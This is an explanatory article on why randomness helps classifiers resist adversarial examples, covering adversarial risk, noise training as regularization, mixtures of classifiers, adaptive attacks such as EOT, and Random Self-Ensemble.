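# Why randomness helps against adversarial inputs: explanations of randomized defenses

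## Adversarial inputs, randomized classifiers and the explanations on offer

A classifier gives every input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers on spam filters were the first to know of the problem, according to *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021). It became a large subject of its own after 2013, when work on image recognition showed that edits too small for a person to notice could change a neural network's answer.

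Many defenses against such inputs add randomness. Some add noise to the image or inside the network, some pick at random among several classifiers, and some randomly edit a prompt before a language model reads it. The researchers who propose these defenses disagree about why randomness should help. Theoretical results even appear to conflict on whether randomized classifiers have any advantage. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) starts from this apparent conflict.

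### Risk with and without an attacker

The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a norm, which is a rule for calculating the size of a change. Norms are used as a stand-in for human perception because nobody has a formula for which changes a person fails to notice. The ℓ∞ norm of a change to an image is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. For this dataset, *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.031 as a typical ℓ∞ budget and 0.4 to 0.8 as typical ℓ2 budgets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then 0.031 is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

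Let h be a classifier, x an input and y its true label. The 0/1 loss, written 1{h(x) ≠ y}, is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. Risk is the average of this loss over the inputs the classifier will meet, in other words its error rate:

Risk(h) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} ]

Adversarial risk puts the attacker inside the average. The attacker replaces each x by the worst x′ within the budget ε, and only then does the loss count:

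AdvRisk(h) = E[ sup 1{h(x′) ≠ y} ], with the supremum over all x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The supremum is the highest value that the loss reaches or approaches in that range, so a single bad x′ there makes the example count as an error. Since the attacker may leave x alone, adversarial risk is at least as high as risk, and the difference is the damage the attacker does.

### Answers drawn from a distribution

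A randomized classifier m is a map from each input to a probability distribution over labels. To get an answer, one draws a label from m(x). Suppose the distribution for a photograph of a cat is 0.7 cat, 0.2 dog and 0.1 truck. The draw is wrong with probability 0.3, and that probability is the loss: 1 − m(y|x), where m(y|x) is the probability of the true label. A deterministic classifier is the special case with all the mass on one label, so one set of definitions covers both kinds:

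AdvRisk(m) = E[ sup (1 − m(y|x′)) ], over the same x′ as before

In this definition, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give the attacker unlimited queries and full access to the architecture and the gradients (the directions in which small changes to the input raise the loss fastest). Only the outcome of the next draw is hidden. The definition also assumes that a single draw decides whether the attack succeeds. An attacker who can try five times against a classifier that errs 40% of the time gets at least one error with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, about 92%. Adversarial risk is a long-run error rate, so it can look acceptably low even when the attacker needs only one success.

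Without an attacker, the lowest attainable risk is the same for randomized and deterministic classifiers, according to *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021). This is easy to see for a mixture, which is a finite set of classifiers from which one is drawn at random to answer each query. The mixture's risk is the average of its members' risks, so it cannot be lower than the best member's risk. With an attacker, the mixture's adversarial risk can be lower than the average of its members' adversarial risks, because the attacker must use one x′ against the whole mixture, and the x′ that fools one member may not fool another. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the mixture's adversarial risk is never higher than this average.

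### Three uses of randomness

The word "randomized" covers three procedures that authors often conflate. In one, the trainer adds noise to the images or to a hidden layer only during training, so the finished classifier is deterministic. Engineers have used input noise this way for decades to keep models from overfitting, and they started long before anyone proposed it as a defense.

Other systems, which are randomized classifiers in the strict sense, make a fresh random draw for each answer and return whatever label comes out. Still others run the same input many times under noise and return the most frequent label. With enough draws the vote always comes out the same way, so the result is a deterministic classifier, called the smoothed classifier (randomized smoothing adds mathematical certificates to it). *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier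 and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the noisy network it studies from randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier out of that network. One system can combine several of these uses. The same group's 2021 experiments used noise in training and then a single noisy pass per image at prediction, so a good score there does not show whether the training noise or the prediction noise was responsible.

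Suppose a randomized classifier outputs the right label with probability 0.6 at some input and a wrong one with probability 0.4. A single draw errs 40% of the time, while a majority vote over a very large number of draws almost never errs. If an attack lowers the probability of the right label to 0.45, the single draw errs 55% of the time, an increase of 15 percentage points, and the vote almost always errs. A weaker attack that lowered the probability only to 0.52 would raise the single draw's error rate by 8 points, but the vote would still almost never err.

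So a majority vote over unlimited draws protects completely up to a threshold and not at all beyond it, whereas the accuracy of a single draw declines steadily as the shift grows. Votes of practical size fall between the two. When each draw has a 0.6 chance of being right, a majority of 5 draws is wrong about 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 draws about 2%.

### Training and testing against an attacker

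Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples made against it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, write it as a minimum over a maximum. The inner step simulates the attacker by searching for the x′ within the budget that maximizes the loss. The outer step adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on those x′. The inner search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back into the budget whenever it leaves. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, train on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of 2/255 inside an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Adversarial training needs no randomness at prediction, and Xie and colleagues say it is widely recognized as the most successful approach.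 This makes it a natural baseline for randomized defenses. Those defenses often use adversarial training too, and the experimenter then has to work out how much the randomness added.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense, including its random mechanism. Such attacks became the standard test because weaker ones had misled people about how robust defenses were. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* traces the practice to two papers. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues found that many defenses merely spoiled the gradients that attacks rely on. Randomness can do this because the gradient changes with every draw. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more defenses. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that recent work also found existing methods for building mixtures of classifiers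 more vulnerable than first claimed.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the adaptive attack designed for randomized defenses. The attacker runs a candidate input through the defense many times with fresh randomness, averages the gradients and steps along the average, looking for an x′ with high average loss over the random draws. The loss of a randomized classifier is defined as this same average, so EOT is a practical attempt to find the supremum in the definition of adversarial risk. Some defenses' accuracy collapses under EOT, which shows that their adversarial risk was never low.

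### Matching pennies

Some of the explanations use terms from game theory, which are usually illustrated with the game of matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A pure strategy is a fixed choice, such as heads, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium in this game, because the loser could always have won by switching. If both players choose heads with probability one half, neither can do better by changing, so this is an equilibrium. This holds even if the players know each other's probabilities, as long as they don't know each other's actual choices.

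The same situation can arise at a single image. Suppose two classifiers f₁ and f₂ both label x correctly, one perturbation within the budget fools only f₁, another fools only f₂, and none fools both. The attacker always wins against either classifier alone, but only half the time if a fair coin toss decides between them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure this with the matching penny gap, defined as the share of the mixture that can be fooled by at least one perturbation minus the largest share that any single perturbation fools, which here is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. They prove that a mixture's adversarial risk equals the average adversarial risk of its members minus the average gap.

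Their toy example has one data point with half of the total weight and three points of the other class with one sixth each. No linear classifier (one with a straight boundary) has an adversarial risk below 1/3. Picking one of two linear classifiers at random, with equal probability, gives a risk of 1/4. Their formula implies that this improvement of 1/12 comes from a single point of weight 1/6 at which the gap is 1/2.

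This comparison covers only straight boundaries, and a deterministic classifier with a curved boundary might do as well as the random draw. For two classes, the same authors prove that some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as a given randomized one, provided the defender may choose it from outside the original family of classifiers. Most of the theory concerns two classes. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) set out to reduce this limitation in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*.

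### The explanations and what they predict

Three of the explanations attribute the benefit to training with noise. The robust-optimization explanation is that noisy training prepares the classifier for the whole neighborhood of each image, including any adversarial inputs there. The data-augmentation explanation is that the noisy copies give the classifier more examples to learn from. The regularization explanation is that noise acts as a penalty on functions whose output changes steeply.

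The remaining four concern prediction. In the smoothing account, a vote averages the base classifier's answers over a neighborhood, so the surrounding majority outvotes small pockets of error. The continuity account starts from the fact that a deterministic classifier jumps from one label to another at its boundary, while under noise the label distribution changes gradually. If no permitted change to the input moves that distribution by more than a small total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event), then no attack can raise the error by more than that distance. In the mixed-strategy account, the attacker cannot prepare for a choice the defender has not yet made. In the obstruction account, the harmful perturbations all still exist, and the noise only makes them harder to find.

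Three tests distinguish between most of these explanations. In the first, the experimenter fixes the random numbers in advance and tells the attacker what they are. In the second, the attacker averages over the noise, as in EOT. In the third, the defender can choose any deterministic classifier, and the experimenter checks whether the randomized one still does better.

| Explanation | Gain with the noise frozen at test time | Gain against an averaging attacker | Lead over a freely chosen deterministic classifier |
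|---|---|---|---|
| Robust optimization, data augmentation, regularization | Stays, since it lies in the trained weights | Stays | None: the trained network is deterministic |
| Smoothing | Lost with one frozen draw, kept by a vote over many | Stays | None: the vote is deterministic |
| Continuous map to label distributions | Lost with one frozen draw, because the jumps return | Stays, since the bound concerns the average | No claim |
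| Mixed strategy | Lost: the attacker answers the fixed choice | Stays | Yes in the strong form; in the weak form, only over the members of the mixture |
| Obstruction of the search | Lost: the gradients are exact again | Lost | None |

The three training accounts make the same predictions throughout, so distinguishing them requires experiments on the training itself. The mixed-strategy and obstruction accounts both predict that freezing the randomness removes the gain. An ablation showing that fresh randomness matters is therefore not evidence for the mixed-strategy account until someone has also run an averaging attack.

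A defender can freeze one random draw or many. Ahmadi and colleagues analyze the second option, in which the defender draws a number of random settings once, keeps them, and returns the majority label. They prove that, with enough settings, this fixed vote errs under attack on few inputs beyond those where the randomized classifier's worst-case error probability was already close to one half or above it. This result covers smoothing well, but not the coin toss between f₁ and f₂, where the worst-case error is exactly one half. There a fixed vote fails, because whichever classifier came up more often decides every answer and the attacker needs to fool only that one. The number of settings required can also be very large. For CIFAR-10 images with whole-number pixel values, an attack budget of 8 brightness steps and a margin of 0.1 below one half, the theorem's formula gives about 90 million.

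The same authors tested a defense by Dong and Xu in which three quarters of the filters in a network's first layer are random and redrawn for every prediction. They compared a vote over 30 fresh draws with a vote over 11 networks whose filters stayed fixed. The fixed version did slightly better, with 63.0% accuracy against 62.5% under PGD and 67.0% against 65.9% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. This may suggest that fresh randomness contributed nothing, but the two versions also differed in training, because each of the 11 networks had trained with its own fixed filters. AutoAttack is normally the harsher test, yet both versions were more accurate under it than under PGD, which suggests that the attacks fell short of the worst case.

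## Training on noisy images: data augmentation, regularization and robust optimization

The simplest way to use noise against adversarial examples is to add it only during training. Each time the trainer uses an image x, they add a vector ξ of Gaussian noise, with an independent random number of mean zero and standard deviation σ for each pixel value, and keep the label unchanged. At prediction, the network receives the image without added noise. The robust-optimization, data-augmentation and regularization accounts all apply to this procedure, and they are best compared through the training loss.

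### Noise as a penalty on steep functions

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, calculated how the noise changes this loss. He was interested in how well networks do on new data and did not discuss attackers.

Let L(x) be the loss at image x with the label held fixed. For small noise, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + ξ·∇L(x) + ½ ξᵀH(x)ξ

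where ∇L is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Now average over the noise. The linear term vanishes, because for every ξ that raises the loss to first order, −ξ is equally likely and lowers it by the same amount. In the quadratic term, the product of the noise on two different pixels averages to zero, and the square of the noise on one pixel averages to σ². Only the diagonal of the Hessian remains, and the sum of the diagonal is the trace:

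E[L(x + ξ)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) tr H(x)

So training with noise minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on curvature. For a network with a single output f(x) and the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², the trace has two parts:

tr H(x) = ‖∇f(x)‖² + (f(x) − y) Δf(x)

Here Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f. The squared gradient penalizes steepness. The Δf part is awkward, since it can be negative without limit. Bishop's main result is that it drops out at the minimum. The function that minimizes the squared loss is the average label for each x, and the noise shifts this function only by an amount of order σ². The error f(x) − y therefore averages to nearly zero over the labels that occur with x, and the whole term contributes only at order σ⁴. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on this term compared with the direct expansion, which makes no difference to the result.) The trainer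 is left minimizing

E[L(x)] + (σ²/2) E[‖∇f(x)‖²]

Penalties on squared derivatives are called Tikhonov regularization. If f is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere and the penalty is (σ²/2)‖w‖², which is weight decay.

The argument holds only when the noise is small, data are plentiful, and the network is flexible enough to represent the average label. Under those conditions, a trainer could compute the penalty and minimize it directly, without random numbers, and get the same network. Bishop proposes this as a practical alternative. In a companion paper, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), Bishop compares noise with explicit penalties, early stopping and the choice of architecture, and prefers explicit penalties for most applications. On this account, randomness helps only as a convenient way to calculate the penalty.

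Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true label. For this loss, Bishop derives the penalty (σ²/2)‖∇f‖² / (f(1 − f)), where f is now a probability. If f comes from a raw score a through the logistic function, this equals (σ²/2) f(1 − f)‖∇a‖². The factor f(1 − f) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Small noise therefore flattens the score mainly near the decision boundary and has little effect at images the network classifies confidently.

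### Average loss and worst-case loss

Robust optimization is a branch of applied mathematics in which one chooses the decision with the best outcome under the worst disturbance from a given set. Applied to classifiers, it gives the objective of adversarial training:

minimize E[ max L(x + δ) ], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For small ε and an ℓ2 budget, the attacker increases the loss most by stepping along the gradient, and the inner maximum is approximately L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, and the norm in the formula becomes the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. This ℓ∞ step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) describes such gradient steps as a heuristic for the full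 problem.

Both objectives penalize steep functions, which is why people easily take noise training for a kind of robust optimization. A linear model with squared loss shows how far the resemblance goes, because both quantities have exact formulas there. Write r = f(x) − y for the model's existing error on an image:

Average loss under noise: ½r² + ½σ²‖w‖²

Worst loss within an ℓ2 budget: ½r² + ε|r|‖w‖ + ½ε²‖w‖²

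If the model fits the image perfectly, then r = 0, and noise with σ = ε gives the same penalty as the attacker. If it doesn't, the attacker can also shift the output in the direction of the existing error. That adds the middle term, which is the largest part of the damage when ε is small. Noise has no such term because it is as likely to reduce the error as to increase it.

Even with a perfect fit, noise must be much larger than an attacker's perturbation to produce the same penalty. With d pixel values, noise of standard deviation σ has a typical length of σ√d. The noise that matches the penalty from an attacker with budget ε is therefore √d times as long as the attacker's perturbation, or about 55 times as long for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Shortening the noise to length ε would shrink the penalty by a factor of 3,072.

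### Attackers with a shared budget

There are models for which a penalty and a worst case are exactly the same thing. A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that answers with the sign of w·x + b. It trains on the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0) with labels y = ±1, which is zero for points well on the correct side of the boundary and grows linearly for the others. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let an attacker move the training points x₁, …, xₘ by δ₁, …, δₘ, with total length Σ‖δᵢ‖ at most c. They prove that minimizing the worst-case total hinge loss is equivalent to minimizing

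c‖w‖ + Σ max(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), 0)

which is the ordinary SVM with a norm penalty and no attacker.

Moving a point by one unit of length raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖, so a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖. The theorem assumes that no line or plane separates the two classes perfectly, so every classifier has some training point on the wrong side, where the hinge loss can rise at the full rate of ‖w‖ per unit. The attacker reaches the maximum by using the whole budget on that point.

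This attacker differs from the one in the definition of adversarial risk, who may move every image by up to ε. Against that attacker the total loss is Σ max(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖, 0). The penalty is inside the hinge, so a correctly classified point that is far enough from the boundary adds nothing. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets for every point too pessimistic for corrupted data, where the worst perturbation is unlikely to happen to all points at once. But an attacker who alters each image on its way to the classifier does give every point its worst perturbation.

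The assumption about separability also limits the result. With a Gaussian kernel, a common way to give an SVM curved boundaries, the data are always separable in the space where the SVM works, so the penalty is only an upper bound on what the attacker can add. Large neural networks also tend to fit their training data almost perfectly.

Similar equivalences hold for regression. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) shows that ridge regression, which minimizes ‖Au − b‖ + γ‖u‖ over the coefficients u, is the same as minimizing the worst value of ‖(A + Δ)u − b‖ over all changes Δ to the data table A whose total size is at most γ. Here too, the limit applies to all the rows together. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey, gives an equivalence for the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and attributes this sparsity to robustness against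 a suitable set of disturbances. These theorems justify the claim that regularization is a form of robust optimization, but only for linear models and for attackers whose total change to the data set is limited.

Sinha and colleagues carry the idea of a shared budget over to neural networks with distributionally robust optimization. Their attacker moves the whole data distribution P₀ to another distribution P, and pays for the move. The price is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of carrying the probability mass of P₀ to where P has it, with the squared distance as the usual cost per unit of mass. The attacker may move some images a long way if others stay put. Instead of fixing the budget, the authors charge a price γ for each unit of cost, and the loss at an image becomes

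max over x′ of L(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖²

If γ is large enough compared with the curvature of the loss, this expression has a single peak and ordinary gradient ascent finds it. The training procedure draws an image, perturbs it to reach the peak and updates the network on the result, which takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. A large γ means a weak attacker, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate perturbations. The guarantee also requires a smooth network. For networks built from ReLU units, which have kinks, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard.

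Noise training fits the network to one particular distribution near P₀, the data blurred by Gaussian noise, which lies within an average squared distance of dσ² from P₀. Distributionally robust training fits the network to whichever distribution within that same distance gives the highest loss.

### A boundary that noise rarely reaches

A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images can illustrate how much easier a noisy neighbor is to classify than the worst one. Suppose the classifier's weight vector w has length 1 and an image lies at distance 0.5 from the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 × √3,072, about 13.9, so the noisy image is almost 28 times as far from the original as the boundary is.

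The classifier still gets the noisy image right nearly every time. Only the component of the noise along w can change the answer, because the rest moves the image parallel to the boundary. That component is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.25, so it exceeds the required 0.5, or two standard deviations, only 2.3% of the time. An attacker who knows w can move the image by 0.5 along it and always succeed. If the entries of w all have the same magnitude, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.009 per pixel value is enough, which is about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps.

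The same arithmetic limits what a trainer can gain by making noise errors rarer. With σ = 0.25, an error rate of 2.3% corresponds to a distance of 0.5, one in a thousand to 0.77, and one in a million to 1.19. Making errors in noise more than 20,000 times rarer therefore increases the distance an attacker must cover by a factor of only a little over two.

### Error rates in noise and distance to the boundary

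Real classifiers have curved boundaries. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested whether the linear calculation still describes them. If μ is the error rate at an image under noise of standard deviation σ, then for a linear classifier the distance from the image to the nearest error is

distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The dimension doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only for the comparison with the noise: an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts an error at distance 0.23, whereas the noise itself has a typical length of 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in 3,072.

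The researchers tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Some networks had ordinary training, others trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one CIFAR-10 network had adversarial training. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and they used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction. On this basis, they claim that adversarial examples are no closer than one should expect from how often the networks fail in noise.

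However, the search gives only an upper limit on the true distance, which can matter a lot, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The model classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong label found an error belonging to a different class at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

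The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees part of the link for boundaries of any shape. If noisy copies of an image are errors with probability μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance to an error equals this bound when the error region has a flat boundary. For σ = 0.6, the error rate has to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the typical noisy copy can be more than 5 away from an error. The inequality applies to distances from the noisy copies and doesn't prove anything about distances from the clean image, where an attacker usually starts.

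Ford and colleagues found that five networks, including the adversarially trained one, came close to this limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had moved errors away from noisy images mainly by making errors in noise rarer. On clean images, noise training and adversarial training both raised the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training raised the noise level more and adversarial training raised the distance more. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the linear prediction, with its nearest errors farther away than predicted. Adversarial training apparently pushes the boundary back in the directions an attacker would use, which noise seldom samples.

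A network can be robust to small attacks without being robust to noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network was 78.2% accurate under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round pixel values to black or white, which cancels small ℓ∞ changes but fails under larger noise.

The link between robustness to noise and robustness to attack is still useful for checking other defenses. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defenses that attackers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, on images with Gaussian noise. None improved accuracy. A defense that had moved the decision boundary farther from the images probably would have, so the test can expose a defense that only disrupts the attacker's gradients.

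Networks trained on noisy images can also remain inaccurate on new noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.15 was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images but only 77.5% accurate on noisy test images. With σ = 0.25, test accuracy was 62.2%. Noisy copies of the same photographs can't replace new photographs. When a network was trained and tested with σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand under noise. By the linear formula, each of those images has a misclassified input within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.31. Randomized smoothing has the same difficulty because its base classifier must be accurate on noisy images.

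The robustness that networks gain from training on noise is also fairly specific to noise. On a benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, training with noise of σ up to 0.1 raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 81.2%, about the same as adversarial training at 80.9%. Noise training raised accuracy on speckle noise from 62.8% to 91.1%, but lowered accuracy on images with altered contrast from 92.2% to 58.9%. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on the altered-contrast images, to 77.0%.

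### How many noisy copies guarantee a margin

In the data-augmentation account, noisy copies work as extra examples that keep the boundary away from the data. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) show how many copies this takes when a linear classifier can separate the data. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest original training point. Their guarantee must hold for every linear classifier that gets all the original and artificial points right, including the one that passes closest to the data.

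With d input dimensions, no scheme can guarantee a positive margin with fewer than d + 1 artificial points. Exactly d + 1 points are enough for the best possible margin, but placing them requires knowing the best boundary already. Noise doesn't use such knowledge. Suppose each artificial point is a training point plus a random vector of length r. If there are M artificial points in total, then with probability at least 1 − p the guaranteed margin is no more than

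r √( (2 ln M + 2 ln(1/p)) / d )

This is because, as in the linear example, a random vector of length r moves an image only about r/√d toward the boundary, and even the best of many such vectors doesn't move it much further. With d = 3,072 and ten million noisy copies (200 passes over 50,000 training images), the guaranteed margin is at most 12% of r with 99% probability. Bringing the margin close to r would require on the order of 10⁶⁶⁷ copies.

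The solution is to use noise much longer than the desired margin. With N noisy copies of each training point in d dimensions, the two classes remain separable with high probability for noise up to roughly √(d/ln N) times as long as the best possible margin. At that length, making a number of copies of each point proportional to d² guarantees a fixed fraction of the best margin. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, the theorem's formulas allow noise almost ten times as long as the best margin and guarantee about 18% of that margin, but they require 9.4 million copies of each image. If the noise is longer than the best margin by a factor of a large enough constant times √d, noisy copies of one class land among those of the other and no linear classifier can separate them.

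Rajput and colleagues extend these bounds to a family of curved classifiers that give a single label to the space between nearby points of the same class. For some data sets of n points, any such guarantee requires more than n(d + 1) artificial points if the trainer makes them by slightly changing the data. For CIFAR-10, that would be about 154 million points, compared with the ten million above.

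These requirements are for a guarantee that covers even the worst classifier that fits the data, but actual training doesn't look for the worst one. A linear SVM, for example, finds the largest margin without any artificial points. The results do rule out the explanation that noisy copies protect an image simply by surrounding it, because no feasible number of copies can surround an image closely in 3,072 dimensions. If noise training helps, it is because the network generalizes from the copies it has seen, plausibly because Bishop's penalty favors smoothness.

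### Measured robustness under attack

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a way to measure this kind of smoothness. They draw a straight line from a training image that the network assigns to class i to an adversarial example that it assigns to class j. Along the line, the probability of i minus the probability of j falls from a positive to a negative value. Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of the line where this difference lies between two chosen values, 0 and 0.75 in most of their experiments. For a linear classifier with weights w and a logistic output, the thickness is about 1.95/‖w‖, so halving the weights doubles it. The margin is a special case of boundary thickness.

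Among the adversarially trained networks in these experiments, those with thicker boundaries tended to have higher accuracy under attack and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The margin didn't distinguish more robust networks from less robust ones. The evidence for thickness is a correlation across training settings, so it may be more a sign of robustness than a cause.

They also tested noisy mixup, which uses noise to thicken the boundary. Mixup is a form of data augmentation that trains on blends of two images and their labels. In noisy mixup, one of the two images is sometimes pure noise with the label "none". Adding noise to an image and keeping its label is a different method, but neither method trains on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, against a 20-step gradient attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness steps, accuracy rose from 2.0% with mixup to 11.7% with noisy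 mixup. With a budget of 4 brightness steps, it rose from 6.3% to 25.7%. Against adversarial examples made on a different network, it rose from 46.3% to 78.0%. The gain in percentage points is largest when the attacker lacks access to the network's gradients, and an attacker with access still defeats the network on most images.

For plain Gaussian augmentation, Ford and colleagues likewise report a moderate gain under gradient attacks, smaller than the gain from adversarial training. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) reports a more favorable result on an artificial visual task with an approximately unlimited supply of training data. Adversarial examples still existed almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to inputs that the task could actually produce cut adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect against an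 unrestricted attacker. The remaining errors were mostly near the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the images hard. Kindermans and Staats interpret these results to mean that ordinary training leaves the network's answers undetermined outside the thin set of realistic images, and that noise thickens this set. This is the most convincing case for the data-augmentation account, but it may depend on the supply of data, because noise training generalizes badly from the limited number of photographs in CIFAR-10.

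Adversarial training remains the standard method, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), although it often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares faster versions of adversarial training, with and without added noise, that take a single gradient step. Such training can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under attack suddenly drops to near zero while accuracy on clean images stays high. RS-FGSM and N-FGSM try to prevent this by adding random noise to the image before the step. The paper proposes lᵖ-FGSM, which uses no noise and instead changes the norm that limits the step. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

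| Single-step training | Noise before the step | ℓ∞ budget 2/255 | ℓ∞ budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | No | 74.7% | 61.6% |
| RS-FGSM | Yes | 71.5% | 54.9% |
| N-FGSM | Yes | 73.1% | 59.8% |
| lᵖ-FGSM | No | 76.1% | 62.1% |

At these small budgets, both versions with noise did worse than both versions without it. At 8/255, lᵖ-FGSM reached 42.4% under AutoAttack, well above the 11.7% that noisy mixup reached at the same budget under a weaker attack. The networks differed, so the size of the gap is only a rough indication.

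In the linear example, most of the length of plain noise lies in directions that don't affect the answer, which suggests that noise concentrated in the sensitive directions should work better. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) tries this by injecting noise into the network, shaped by how the network's activations respond when the input changes. Noise shaped by the responses to adversarial examples worked best against attackers with full access and small budgets. Noise shaped by the responses to random Gaussian changes came close, which suggests that random changes can reveal much of what the network is sensitive to, even though they seldom cause errors.

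## Noise inside the network: Random Self-Ensemble and Parametric Noise Injection

A defender can also add noise to the values passed between a network's layers and leave the noise on at prediction. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) introduces a defense of this kind, Random Self-Ensemble (RSE). RSE puts a noise layer before every convolution layer, the kind of layer that slides small filters across an image. The noise layer adds independent Gaussian noise to each value that passes through it. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is 0.2 at the input, or about 51 of the 255 brightness steps, and 0.1 at the inner layers.

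Each training update draws fresh noise and computes the gradient through the noisy network. At prediction, the defender runs the same image through the network n times with new noise each time, adds up the class probabilities, and returns the class with the highest total. The main experiments use n = 50, although accuracy on clean images hardly improves beyond about n = 10.

### An ensemble stored as one network

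Each draw of the noise ε turns the network into a slightly different classifier f_ε. Liu and colleagues therefore describe RSE as an ensemble of infinitely many classifiers that takes up the memory of one. To show that this ensemble is accurate, they use Jensen's inequality:

E[−log f_ε(y|x)] ≥ −log E[f_ε(y|x)]

Training minimizes the left side of the inequality, which is an upper bound on the right side, the loss of the ensemble's averaged prediction. If the true label gets probability 0.9 in one draw and 0.5 in another, the average loss is 0.40, while the loss of the average probability, 0.7, is 0.36. The inequality explains why RSE works on clean images, but it doesn't account for an attacker.

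Random Self-Ensemble explains its robustness using the Lipschitz constant, the highest rate at which a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. It expands the loss in the noise, much as Bishop did, and gets a penalty of σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian. It then assumes that the loss is convex and replaces the trace with the Lipschitz constant. This substitution is wrong because the trace measures curvature and the Lipschitz constant measures slope, and a linear function can be steep without having any curvature. The expansion also requires very small noise, and 0.2 is not small for a pixel.

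The paper also gives a different kind of reason, the obstruction account, in which noise at prediction time perturbs the gradient and so disrupts attacks that use it.

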